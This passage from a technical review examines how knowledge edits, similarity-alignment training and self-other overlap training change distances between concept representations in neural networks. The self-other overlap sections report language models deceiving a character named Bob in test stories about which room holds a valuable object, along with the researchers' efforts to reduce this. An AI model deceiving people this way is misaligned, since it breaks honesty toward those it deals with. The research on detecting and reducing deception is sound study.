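Each edit targeted a fact in one of the three cycles. The editing method used facts from a second cycle to limit side effects. The researchers kept the third cycle out of the edit and used it to test unrelated knowledge. They rotated these roles among the cycles.

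### Measuring the distortion

Let D₀ be the table of distances between all pairs of entities before the edit, and D* the same table afterwards. The distortion is

R = ‖D* − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

Suppose concepts A, B and C lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2. The distances are 1 for AB, 1 for BC and 2 for AC. An edit moves C to −1, so the order becomes C, A, B. The distance AB is still 1, but AC is now 1 and BC is 2. Every pair appears twice in the table, which cancels out, so

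R = √(0² + 1² + 1²) / √(1² + 1² + 2²) = √2 / √6 ≈ 0.58

R measures how much the distances between concepts change, whether or not their order does. If the edit instead moved the concepts to 0, 2 and 4, every distance would double and R would be 1, even though the order would be intact. R would also be 1 if all three collapsed onto one point, which would destroy the order. Rotating or shifting all the points together leaves R at 0, even if later layers can no longer read them.

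Suppose n entities lie on a perfect circle and an edit moves only its target to another point on the circle. Only the target's distances to the other entities change, and R cannot exceed about 2/√n, which is 0.044 for 2,048 entities. A much larger R means that the edit also moved many entities it was not supposed to touch.

### What the edits did

Some edits were corrections, in which ROME replaced a wrong answer with the right one. Even these lowered direct recall by an average of about 22 points per correction, with nearly the same drop in all three cycles. Compositional inference fell by 30 to 32 points.

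Other edits inserted false facts by replacing the correct entity with another that was one to four steps away in the cycle. The table shows the results for four editing methods on the cycle that the edit did not involve. PMET is a refinement of MEMIT, and AlphaEdit restricts weight changes to directions that should leave existing keys unaffected.

| Method | Recall lost: correction | Recall lost: 1 step | Recall lost: 2 steps | Recall lost: 4 steps | R: 2 steps | R: 4 steps |
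|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.8 | 1.8 | 67.0 | 77.9 | 21.9 | 28.7 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 1.2 | 51.9 | 70.3 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.8 | 0.9 | 47.5 | 66.1 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| PMET | 2.0 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

A false fact one step away did little harm. With ROME, a false fact two steps away caused a 67-point loss, and one three steps away caused a 76-point loss. The intended change can't explain losses this large, because each cycle contains 16,384 facts and moving one entity would correctly change only a few dozen, all in the edited cycle.

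For false facts one step away, the paper lists R as about 1.8 with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, but gives no units. If these values are plain ratios, as the definition implies, the distances changed by more than their original size while accuracy hardly fell, which could happen if the rings mostly stretched. If they are percentages, R rose from about 0.02 at one step to 0.22 at two steps with ROME. Either way, R at two steps is well above the 0.044 that moving a single entity on a circle could produce.

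Two steps around a ring of 2,048 entities is an angle of only 0.35 degrees, so the size of the requested change probably doesn't explain the damage. The value v* chosen by the method is a more likely cause. ROME optimizes v* to make the model give the new answer while limiting other changes to the subject, but nothing requires v* to lie on the ring. By the formula above, the edit also adds some multiple of v* − Wk* to the output for every other key, which moves all these outputs along the same line. A large enough change would spread the ring's points along that line and mix up their order.

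Nishi and colleagues conclude that distortion increases with edit distance for every method. Their figures clearly support this from distance one to distance two, but beyond that R keeps rising only for ROME. With MEMIT, the loss of recall grew from 52 to 70 points between distances two and four, while R barely changed.

### How closely accuracy follows distortion

Across models with different corrective edits, a linear fit on R accounted for about 90% of the variation in average accuracy loss (r² = 0.905). Each model had received one edit by the same method, so the number of edits can't explain the relationship.

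The relationship between R and lost recall does not carry over from one method to another. ROME at two steps and MEMIT at four steps lowered recall by similar amounts, 67 and 70 points, but R was 21.9 for ROME and 7.7 for MEMIT. An editor therefore could not set a safe limit for R with one method and apply it to another. This may be partly because R counts harmless stretching as well as broken order. A measure based on nearest neighbours, such as the share of entities whose neighbours on the ring stay the same, might transfer better.

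The paper's pictures of broken rings are weaker evidence than R. To make the pictures clearer, the researchers used the edited model's answers to choose which entities to include when they computed the map, so a picture can look disordered partly because the answers are wrong. R doesn't have this problem because it uses only the distances. The researchers also published maps made without this step, and the rings still flatten and clump together in those.

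### Months and cities in pretrained models

To check whether large models behave the same way, Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to change the order of the months in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The prompts stated which month comes a given number of months after another, and the edits inserted answers that were one to three months off. At layer 19, the earliest layer where the researchers saw a clear ring of months, larger errors caused more distortion. They also tested Llama on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU benchmark, and they present the Llama experiments as support for the link between distortion and lost ability. Distortion increased in the same way in Mamba 2.8B, a language model that does not use attention, but they could not run the benchmark on it because it was not trained to follow instructions.

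Another version of the paper reports a similar test with ROME and GPT-2. The ring of months kept its shape with errors of up to three months but lost it at four and five. Accuracy on a separate reasoning task declined gradually as the error grew, with a marked drop at four months. This agrees with the synthetic result, although the ring broke at a different number of steps. The steps differ in size, since neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart on an even ring and neighbouring entities in the synthetic world are less than a fifth of a degree apart.

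The effect was much weaker for concepts that don't form a ring. The researchers took the five largest cities in each of five European countries and used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it placed a city in another country. Across the 25 cities, choosing the country with the farthest representation produced on average only 15% more distortion than choosing the one with the closest. In the examples they show for Paris, the representations of all the cities and countries moved closer together after the edit. R cannot exceed 1 when every distance shrinks, which is another reason not to rely on R alone.

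### Does the distortion cause the loss?

Nishi and colleagues hypothesize that representation shattering explains why editing harms models. Their results fit this hypothesis well but don't show that the change in geometry causes the harm. The researchers edited facts, and the geometry changed as a consequence. The same change to W alters both the distances between entities' representations and the answers that later parts of the model compute from those representations. Distortion could therefore increase as accuracy falls even if the model made no use of the distances.

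An edit to one cycle distorted all three about equally, even though the model keeps its representations of the three cycles in separate clusters. The damage is consistent with such a shared cause. A very small network with many overlapping keys would show the same damage whether or not its concepts formed rings.

However, the model had to base its inferences on something more general than memorized facts, and the rings are the obvious candidate. Corrections also hurt compositional inference more than recall. We would expect this if the model chains steps around a ring, but errors of any kind would also do more harm to a task that needs two correct steps.

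Researchers could separate these explanations by making pairs of edits that disturb the model's values equally on average but distort the distances by different amounts. If accuracy followed R within each pair, the case for the geometry would be much stronger. They could also change the weights at random by the same amount to see whether any disturbance of that size gives the same relationship. Finally, they could restore the old distances after an edit and check whether the lost abilities return.

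These results apply to edits to a model's weights, not to edits to the SAE dictionary alone. Even with weight edits, a larger R could come from changes in feature strengths rather than angles. Checking only the intended pair of concepts is still not enough, because in the synthetic world the edited fact could be in place while most of the others were wrong.

R also combines intended and unintended changes. Any successful relational edit will raise it, so an editor should calculate it separately for the pairs meant to stay the same. Some facts related to the edited one should also change. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) uses models trained from scratch on synthetic facts to argue that an edit carries over to related facts only if the model represents relations with a suitable structure. The paper does not establish that large pretrained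 models have this structure.

### An analysis of fragile directions

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) try to explain the harm in large models and predict when it will occur. They observe that a layer's activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. For each direction, they divide the shift caused by an edit by the typical size of the activations before the edit. A shift of 0.01 has a relative size of 0.01 where activations typically measure 1, and 100 where they typically measure 0.0001. Their theorem that equal shifts are relatively larger in directions where activations are typically smaller follows directly from this definition. They suggest that large relative shifts disrupt the geometry that later layers depend on.

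They edited models many times in a row to see whether the measure predicts failure. At each checkpoint, they took the median relative shift in each edited layer and averaged these medians over the layers. The table gives the rank correlation between this average and the model's performance on four tests. WISE, one of the methods tested, puts its edits in additional parameters.

| Method | Recall of edited facts | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions | Inferences from edited facts |
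|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −0.86 | −0.86 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| MEMIT | −0.96 | −0.42 | −0.73 | −0.81 |
| WISE | −0.77 | −0.08 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The measure tracks the decline well for ROME and on three of the four tests for MEMIT. For WISE, only the correlation with recall is statistically significant, and for AlphaEdit none is. The p-values are based on only nine checkpoints per method. More importantly, the shift grows and performance falls as edits accumulate, so anything else that grew with the number of edits would show a similar correlation. The synthetic experiment avoids this problem because it compares models that have each received one edit.

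The measure is far too sensitive to serve as a warning sign. Ren and colleagues made a single ROME edit to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained for reasoning. In most of the layers they measured, 4,095 of 4,096 directions had a relative shift above 1, which they consider a substantial distortion. Yet after ten ROME edits, the model's average accuracy on reasoning tests had fallen by only 2.74 points. AlphaEdit produced equally widespread shifts in those layers, and reasoning accuracy was nearly unchanged even after 100 edits.

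The measurements also show signs of a problem. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average size of the shift at layer 30 after one edit was 9.00 for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit alike, with the same spread and maximum. One layer later, it was between 0.03 and 0.53. Three different methods are unlikely to produce identical figures, and such a large shift is unlikely to shrink so much in one layer. A mismatch between the texts used before and after the edit could produce this pattern.

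Ren and colleagues compared the 2,000 strongest directions before and after AlphaEdit edits, scoring their agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). After the first four edits, the scores were 0.003, 0.940, 0.936 and 0.002. These results are odd too, because accumulating damage should not disappear after the second edit and return after the fourth.

The ability tests, which don't depend on these measurements, show that repeated editing is often destructive. After 100 edits with ROME, the reasoning model's accuracy on the reasoning tests was close to zero. After ten edits with MEND, which uses a second network to predict the weight changes, it was already zero. AlphaEdit preserved the model's general reasoning, but the model often failed to connect the new facts to anything else. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct edited with AlphaEdit scored 69.5% on the edited facts but only 8.6% on questions that required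 inferring something from them.

Ren and colleagues got better results with a method that stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. In the reasoning model, it scored 90% on the edited facts and 45% on inferences from them, compared with 46% and 8% for AlphaEdit. The method leaves the weights and their geometry unchanged, but answers take longer to produce. It is also less useful for changing how the model represents the relation between two concepts than for updating a fact.

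### Edits designed to protect the geometry

Ren and colleagues conclude that weight-editing methods consistently damage a model's core abilities, though they describe their theory as a hypothesis that further tests could refute. More recent results suggest that the damage depends heavily on the method.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, insert long passages of text and add a penalty for disturbing everything else. If Δ is the change in the weight matrix, ψⱼ a direction in the space of keys, and λⱼ the average squared size of keys along it, the penalty is

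Σ λⱼ ‖Δ ψⱼ‖²

This equals the average squared change in the layer's values over ordinary text, so the method directly limits the spillover described earlier. A separate step steers each new edit away from the keys of earlier ones. The researchers also prove that the smallest possible penalty for changing the value of a key k by a vector r is ‖r‖² / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k), where the denominator is the quantity s in the ROME formula. The same change therefore incurs a smaller penalty where s is large, so the method looks for such points in the passage.

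After 500 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.2% on a sentiment test, fell from 83.6% to 82.5% on a grammatical acceptability test, and stayed at 76.5% on a paraphrase recognition test. With two older methods, accuracy fell almost to zero on all three tests within 100 edits. Changing weights therefore doesn't always cause broad damage, at least for a few hundred edits. But these tests probably wouldn't reveal a scrambled order of months, and a method that limits changes to the model's values doesn't separately test the role of distances between concepts.

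A related study looked at angles, though between the rows of a weight matrix instead of between concepts. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, scale every row wᵢ to length 1 and calculate an energy that is high when many rows point in similar directions:

E = Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖⁻ˢ

where the sum runs over all pairs of different rows and the exponent s is a positive constant, unrelated to the s in the ROME formula. They made 5,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with each of six methods. Sharp drops in performance coincided with rapid changes in the energy, and AlphaEdit, which lasted longest, kept the energy most stable.

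They also prove that, for small edits and idealized inputs, a change in the energy sets a minimum on how much the layer's outputs change. But rotating all the rows together can change every output while leaving the energy and every angle the same, so keeping the angles stable does not guarantee that an edit is safe.

These researchers went beyond correlation by changing the edits themselves. They found the directions along which the original weights are strongest and removed or weakened the part of each edit that lay along them. This kept the energy more stable, preserved general abilities better than other methods, and improved editing performance by an average of 16.41% over the best of those methods. Adding the same step to older methods raised their performance by an average of 38.71%.

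This intervention is better evidence for a causal role than a correlation between distortion and failure, but it also removes the part of the edit that would interfere most with existing knowledge. That removal alone could explain the benefit, and the stable angles could be a by-product. A comparison with an edit that disturbs the layer's outputs equally but lets the angles change could test this.

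## Training losses that set distances between representations

Editing a stored fact also shifts the distances between concepts, which makes it hard to tell whether the shift itself does harm. Two research groups instead trained models to change distances directly. One fitted image models to human judgments of similarity. The other moved a language model's activations on prompts about itself closer to its activations on matched prompts about someone else.

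The image models got better at several tasks, but learning from few examples improved only when training also preserved the distances between close neighbours. The language models gave far fewer deceptive answers, but the tests don't show whether they became more honest or partly lost the ability to tell whose goal was whose. Both studies changed the models' own representations without using an SAE, so their results apply only indirectly to SAE features.

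### Fitting an image model to human judgments

In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) started from THINGS, a dataset of 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people. For each judgment, a person looked at photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. If someone picks the truck from a dog, a cat and a truck, the dog and the cat should be the closest pair.

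The researchers left the image model's weights alone and added a linear map to its output, which turns each image's vector x into Wx + b. Let Sᵢⱼ be the inner product of two mapped vectors. The predicted probability that images a and b are the closest pair among i, j and k is

p(a, b) = exp(Sₐᵦ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

where Sₐᵦ is the inner product for the pair a, b. The global loss is the average of −log p for the pairs that people left together. It falls when W moves those pairs closer and moves the odd ones away.

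The simplest version, the naive transform, minimizes

L_global + λ‖W‖²

The second term keeps the entries of W small to prevent overfitting, but it doesn't keep the new representation similar to the old one.

### How a better overall map can lose detail

THINGS covers 1,854 objects, and the triplets combine them at random. Two breeds of dog seldom appear in the same triplet, so people's choices mostly reflect broad categories such as animals or food. A direction that only distinguishes breeds hardly affects the global loss, so shrinking it reduces the penalty on W by more than it raises that loss.

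Suppose the first coordinate separates animals from vehicles and the second separates breeds. A spaniel is at (1, 0.5) and a beagle at (1, −0.5), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. If W doubles the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth, the dogs move to (2, 0.05) and (2, −0.05), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.999. Animals and vehicles are further apart, but the two breeds are almost indistinguishable. Doubling the first coordinate and leaving the second alone would still raise the cosine similarity to 0.88, so emphasizing a broad category shrinks the angles between its members even if no information is lost.

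The damage was severe in one version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the nearest neighbour of each of 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before and after the transform. Only 12.2% of the images kept the same nearest neighbour.

They then tested few-shot learning by training a simple classifier on five labelled images per class, and its average accuracy fell from 67.7% to 47.6%. With unlimited examples, a linear classifier could compensate for any map that doesn't remove a direction entirely. With only five per class, it is unlikely to learn that a tiny difference matters, so shrinking a distinction can be nearly as harmful as deleting it.

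### Protecting close neighbours

The gLocal transform (short for global-local) adds a loss that protects local structure. For each image i, it turns the cosines cᵢⱼ with all other images into weights that add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = exp(cᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(cᵢₖ/τ)

The local loss is the average of −pᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ over all pairs, where pᵢⱼ is the weight before the transform and qᵢⱼ is the same weight after it. The constant τ, called the temperature, determines how strongly the weights favour the closest images.

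For example, suppose an image has cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 with three others, and τ is 0.1. The weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0002. Swapping the cosines of the two close neighbours raises this image's contribution to the loss by 0.46. Raising the distant image's cosine from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 0.004. The transform can therefore rearrange distant groups with little increase in the loss, while changes among close neighbours increase it over a hundred times as much.

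The full objective is

(1 − a) L_global + a L_local + λ‖W − mI‖²

where a sets the balance between the two losses, I is the identity matrix, and m is the average of W's diagonal entries. The last term pulls W towards a uniform scaling, which changes no angles between directions.

That last term contributed most to preserving nearest neighbours. A version that had it but not the local loss kept the same nearest neighbour for 73.7% of images. Adding the local loss raised this to 76.3%, which still left nearly a quarter of images with a new nearest neighbour.

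The changes were concentrated in a few broad directions. The gLocal representation resembled the naive one more than the original along the ten axes with the most variation, but resembled the original more along the other 758. The protection barely reduced the match with human choices. In the same CLIP model, the naive transform predicted 60.1% of held-out odd-one-out choices and the gLocal transform predicted 60.0%, up from 46.7% before either transform.

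### Few-shot learning and anomaly detection

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested anomaly detection, in which the system sees only images of one class and must flag images of any other. It scores each new image by its distance to the five nearest images it has already seen. The result is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal image, so guessing gives 50%. The table gives average percentages over several datasets. ResNet-50 and ViT-L are two network designs, and LAION-2B is a public set of captioned images.

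| CLIP model | Few-shot: original | Few-shot: naive | Few-shot: gLocal | Anomalies: original | Anomalies: naive | Anomalies: gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.1 | 41.2 | 55.0 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| ViT-L, OpenAI data | 67.7 | 47.6 | 69.9 | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |
| ViT-L, LAION-2B data | 71.1 | 50.7 | 72.3 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

The naive transform lowered few-shot accuracy by 12 to 20 points, but it improved anomaly detection in two of the three models. This makes sense because most anomalies belong to very different classes, so a good overall map is enough to find them. An editor who tested only anomaly detection could have missed the drop in few-shot accuracy.

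The gLocal transform raised every average in the table, with the largest gains on tasks that depend on broad categories. In one of these, Entity-13, a classifier must recognize 13 broad classes from kinds of object absent from its training examples. Accuracy with the OpenAI ViT-L rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. The protection reduced the harm to fine distinctions but did not fully remove it. On the most fine-grained tasks, which involve 100 everyday classes and a set of textures, the two models trained on LAION data lost 0.5 to 1.1 points.

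A control experiment suggests that the content of the judgments matters. When the researchers replaced the human choices with deliberately different ones and refitted the transform, the representation either stayed the same or became substantially worse at the tasks.

The method also helped networks trained only to classify ImageNet photographs very little. These networks improved on the broad-category tasks, but their few-shot results elsewhere barely changed and their anomaly detection did not improve. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that the transform can only reorganize concepts the network already represents. The same limit would apply to an SAE, because rearranging the decoder directions can't add a concept that the activations don't contain.

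### From a linear map to retraining the whole model

The group's later method, AligNet, changes the weights of the image model itself. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced the paper's publication in *Nature* in November 2025.

AligNet gets around the small number of human judgments by using a teacher. The researchers first fitted a linear map to a large image model, this time using estimates of how uncertain people were as well as their choices. They sorted ImageNet photographs into clusters with this teacher and built new triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher assigned a probability to each of the three possible pairs. Other models then learned to match these probabilities by minimizing

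KL(teacher, student) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ is the list of the student's weights and θ₀ is their values before training. The second term discourages large changes to the weights in order to preserve fine structure.

Training changed the distances as intended. Images of the same kind of object moved closer together, and images from different broad categories moved apart. In one model, lizards had been close to plants and fruit that shared their colour, texture or background, but after training they were closer to other animals.

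Muttenthaler and colleagues collected odd-one-out judgments from 473 people at several levels of detail so that they could check fine distinctions separately. On triplets from broadly different categories, the models' agreement with people rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. On triplets from within one category, it went from 46–63% to 59–63%. The model that started at 62.9% on these finer triplets also ended at 62.9%, so the broad changes did not worsen its finer judgments.

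The models also generalized better. With one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, in one case by a factor of 2.7. All models improved on tests whose images showed different kinds of object from the training images, and on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. The largest gain on ImageNet-A was 9.5 percentage points.

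These results are good evidence that changing distances throughout a model need not damage it. They are weaker evidence that human-like distances caused all of the improvement, because the students also learned from a larger model, and some of its other knowledge could have passed to them through the same probabilities. Accuracy did not improve in the remaining eight one-shot cases, so an average gain doesn't guarantee that a particular use is safe.

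The method also depends on the quality of the target distances. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human judgments contain contradictions and may vary between cultures, and that their models do not account for context. A lizard may belong with a snake in a biology lesson and with a leaf in a discussion of camouflage, but a single table of distances can hold only a compromise between the two.

### What the image results imply for SAE features

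The effect of a linear map on an existing SAE can be calculated exactly. If the SAE reconstructs an activation as Df + c, then applying the map to both sides gives

W x + b ≈ (W D) f + (W c + b)

Applying the map W leaves the feature strengths f the same and changes each decoder direction dᵢ to W dᵢ. The matrix of inner products changes from DᵀD to DᵀWᵀW D, so the map edits the relations among all the features at once. An editor can calculate the new angle between any two features before running the model. The reconstruction error becomes W(x − x̂), so it grows along any direction that W stretches.

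In the image experiments, the researchers applied W after the model and trained a new classifier on the result. If W were applied in the middle of a language model, the later layers would receive stretched activations they hadn't adapted to, so the gains on images don't show that the same edit would be harmless in a language model. AligNet changes weights throughout the student model, so no such formula applies, and both the strengths and directions of features could change.

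The gLocal transform rearranges distant groups of image representations but keeps close neighbours close, whereas OrtSAE's orthogonality penalty pushes the closest features apart. The success of gLocal is therefore not evidence that separating close SAE features is safe. Few-shot accuracy collapsed under the naive transform, which suggests that close neighbours need the most care.

Muttenthaler and colleagues expect language models to have similar weaknesses in their overall organization, because next-word training mostly compares likely words with each other, but they did not test this.

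### Making a model represent others as it represents itself

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (December 2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues used a distance loss to reduce deception in language models. They took the idea from empathy research, which links concern for others to overlap between the brain's responses to one's own pain and to someone else's.

The method uses pairs of prompts. In one prompt, the model has the goal of stealing an item and would suggest a room to itself. In the matching prompt, a character called Bob has that goal and the model would suggest a room to Bob. The model processes both, and training reduces

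L = (1/n) ‖a_self − a_other‖²

where the two vectors are the outputs of the attention part of one chosen layer and n is their number of entries. The researchers trained low-rank corrections to the attention weights, using three templates filled in with different items. Nothing in this loss rewards an honest answer, since training never shows the model one.

The main test is a short story in which the model and a burglar named Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Only the model knows which room holds the expensive object and which holds a cheap one. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the researchers counted an answer as deceptive if the model pointed him to the cheap one. The test items and rooms differed from those used in training. For each model, the researchers trained five versions with different random seeds and tested each on 250 examples.

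| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.6% | 17.3% | 7.26 | 7.30 |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 | 8.40 |
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 | 8.50 |

The general-ability scores come from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations that another language model grades from 1 to 10. The smallest model's score did not drop, while the larger two models' scores dropped by 0.41 and 0.46 points. These drops are at least twice the standard deviation across seeds (0.15 and 0.23), so they are probably real. Asking the untrained models to be honest with Bob barely changed their deception rates.

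An earlier abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a drop from 95.2% to 15.9% for Mistral. The rates after training are similar in both versions, but the starting rates differ by more than 20 points, so the size of the reduction seems to depend on how the researchers set up the test.

### Altered scenarios

Carauleanu and colleagues changed Bob's name, the wording of the goal and the wording of the request, separately and in combination. Across the seven resulting versions, the average deception rate fell from 56.7% to 12.4% in Mistral, from 98.4% to 9.9% in Gemma, and from 100% to 0.8% in CalmeRys.

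In two further stories, the conflict took place in a treasure hunt and an escape room. The larger models changed their answers there too, but Mistral changed its answers much less.

| Model | Treasure hunt: before | Treasure hunt: after | Escape room: before | Escape room: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 0% | 98.8% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 99.6% | 0% | 100% | 0.5% |

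Mistral seems to have learned something closely tied to the training prompts. The larger models evidently learned something more general, but the tests are narrow. Every story has two rooms, and the honest answer is always the room with the object that both characters want. A model that had only learned to name that room would get a perfect score on all of them. Random answers would be deceptive about half the time, so the larger models had not merely become confused about which room was which.

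The researchers also tried the method on two simple agents that move around a small space. The first agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and the second tends to follow the first. The reward encouraged the first agent to lure the second to the wrong landmark. Further training with the overlap loss, under the same reward, made the first agent behave more like one trained without any reward for deception. This result held across eight random seeds and shows that the effect isn't limited to language models, though an agent with two layers of 64 units is far simpler than a language model.

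### Does the model still know who is who?

An assistant has to distinguish itself from its user. If a user asks for coffee, the assistant should bring it to the user, not get one for itself. Pushing the two representations together could damage this distinction, and that damage could also explain the results with the burglar. If asked to recommend a room to itself, a model would name the one with the expensive object, so a model that treats Bob as itself would give him the same answer, which happens to be honest.

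Carauleanu and colleagues tested for this with a story in which Bob and the model find the same kind of object in different rooms. The model must then say where Bob thinks the object is. Mistral and Gemma answered correctly every time before and after training, while CalmeRys fell from 100% to 95.2%, so the models had not lost the distinction altogether.

The test is easy, however, because the story mentions the room where Bob saw the object, so the model can find the answer by looking for the room next to Bob's name. It also involves no theft or recommendation, the situations that the training changed. In a harder version of the burglar story, Bob's goal would be the cheap item and the model's goal would be the expensive one. An honest model would send Bob to the cheap item, but a model that confused Bob's goal with its own would send him to the expensive one.

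Two published examples of Mistral's answers hint that the model was confused after training. In the first, before training, the model said it was sending Bob to the wrong room to mislead him. After training, it named the right room but said the plastic fork in the other room was a decoy to mislead others. In the second, the trained model again called the cheap item a decoy, and it argued that a gaming computer was probably in the room where people used it most, although the story already included the computer's location. In both cases, the trained model gave an honest answer but still described a trick in its explanation. Two selected examples can't show how common this is, but grading the explanations as well as the room names would be a simple way to find out.

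The model's structure gives some reason to expect the distinction to survive. The loss compares only the attention output of one layer, while the residual stream also carries the outputs of earlier layers, so later layers can still use information about whether the prompt was about Bob. The researchers also found that the distance between matched prompts across the feed-forward layers fell by 27% in Mistral and 47% in CalmeRys, so the representations remained well apart.

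In Gemma, the distance in the feed-forward layers did not change, even though the model's behaviour changed greatly. The researchers then looked at the attention layers and found a fall of about 30%, but choosing a second measure after the first shows no effect weakens the evidence. As with the knowledge edits, the distances and the behaviour both changed, but the experiment doesn't establish that one caused the other. A useful control would apply the same loss to unrelated pairs of prompts. If deception fell just as much, the cause would be general disruption and not an overlap between self and other.

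The distance between two reconstructions depends on how strongly the SAE features fire as well as on the angles between them, so even a genuine overlap would not show that the angles had changed. Training could lower the distance by making a feature for "you" and a feature for "Bob" fire less, or fire together, without changing the direction of either. Running an SAE for that layer's attention output before and after training would show how much of the change comes from the feature strengths.

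### Pressure to restore the distinction

Another objection is that further training would remove the overlap, because it causes errors in any task that depends on telling people apart. Suppose an agent values someone else's reward partly as its own and predicts a reward of 2 when the other person gets something, but receives 0. If each experience corrects a tenth of the remaining error, the prediction falls to about 0.24 after 20 repetitions.

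Defenders of the approach point out that people keep their empathic reactions despite similar pressure, and that other incentives may sustain the overlap. The human example shows that overlap can last in brains, but not that it would last in a language model.

In the experiment with moving agents, the agent became more honest even though deception was rewarded throughout, but the overlap loss was also applied throughout. Testing whether the change lasts would require turning off that loss while continuing to reward deception. The language model experiment did not test this either, because the models received no further training after the overlap had formed. Further training could undo the change, since blocked behaviour returned under longer training in an experiment that held SAE features in place.

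Carauleanu and colleagues write in their summary that they don't claim the findings extend to all forms of deception or to real deployments, and that models might develop new deceptive strategies. They propose testing models that conceal their intentions over long periods. They also suggest using the labels for "assistant" and "user" as the matched pair. That could extend the effect to many more situations, but it would push hardest against the distinction between assistant and user, which an assistant needs most.

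### Protecting relations that should stay the same

The experiments differ mainly in what they did to limit unintended changes.

| Method | What it changes | Protection for other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Naive transform | A linear map after the model | None beyond keeping the map's entries small |
| gLocal transform | A linear map after the model | Penalties for departing from uniform scaling and for disturbing close neighbours |
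| AligNet | The image model's weights | Penalty for moving the weights from their original values |
| Self-other overlap, language models | Low-rank corrections to attention weights | No term in the loss |
| Self-other overlap, moving agents | The agent's weights | Penalty for moving differently from the original agent |

Only the gLocal transform protects relations directly. Its local loss covers the images in the sample, so it can preserve the distance between two dog breeds only if both appear in that sample. AligNet's penalty doesn't need a sample, but it penalizes changes to all weights equally, even though a small change to an important weight may disturb more relations than a large change to an unimportant one.

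The penalty for the moving agents limits changes to the agent's actions but not to the distances between its internal representations. It also works against the purpose of the training, since the original agent was deceptive. Carauleanu and colleagues introduced it partly to preserve useful distinctions between self and other, and they expect to add a similar term for language models in larger experiments. In their language-model experiments, they relied instead on applying the loss to a single layer and using task-specific prompts. Without a protective term, the loss could in principle reach zero by making that layer's output the same for every prompt. The MT-Bench scores rule out such a collapse, but the paper doesn't report whether unrelated pairs, such as Bob and another character, also moved closer together.

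A loss can also protect a distinction by including pairs that must stay different. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception in Gemma-2-2B. The best method against deception trained the model's outputs instead of the distances between its representations. It used pairs of prompts that differed only in that one contained a false statement and the other a true one. The model had to correct the first and accept the second, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything. The model was also more honest on a separate benchmark and in open-ended conversations. For self-other overlap, equivalent pairs would describe cases where Bob and the model want different things, so should receive different recommendations.

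That method may also have made the model worse at following instructions. Accuracy on an instruction-following test fell by roughly 10 points, although the test had only 200 prompts, so the drop could be due to chance. A real drop would matter even if scores for general knowledge and mathematics did not both fall. Someone who edits relations needs separate tests for broad knowledge, fine distinctions and instruction following, because any one of these can get worse while the others do not.

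The most direct way to adapt this to an SAE would be to apply the gLocal local loss to decoder directions. The editor would set a target cosine for the chosen pair and penalize changes to the close neighbours of all other features. If the chosen features were already close neighbours, they would have to be exempt from the local loss, which would otherwise penalize the edit. The combined loss would protect only the angles between decoder directions, so the editor would still have to check that the features fire on the same text as before and that later layers respond to them in the same way.

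## Changing relations temporarily while the model runs

An edit to the activations lasts only for that run. It can still distort the model's answers, but it can't permanently disrupt a circular arrangement of months the way the knowledge edits did.

Some experiments move a single representation from one concept to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday, without rearranging the concepts. Others rearrange several representations, which changes the distances between them. Only the second kind edits relations, but experiments of the first kind still show what goes wrong when an intervention ignores the existing geometry.

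### Straight and curved paths

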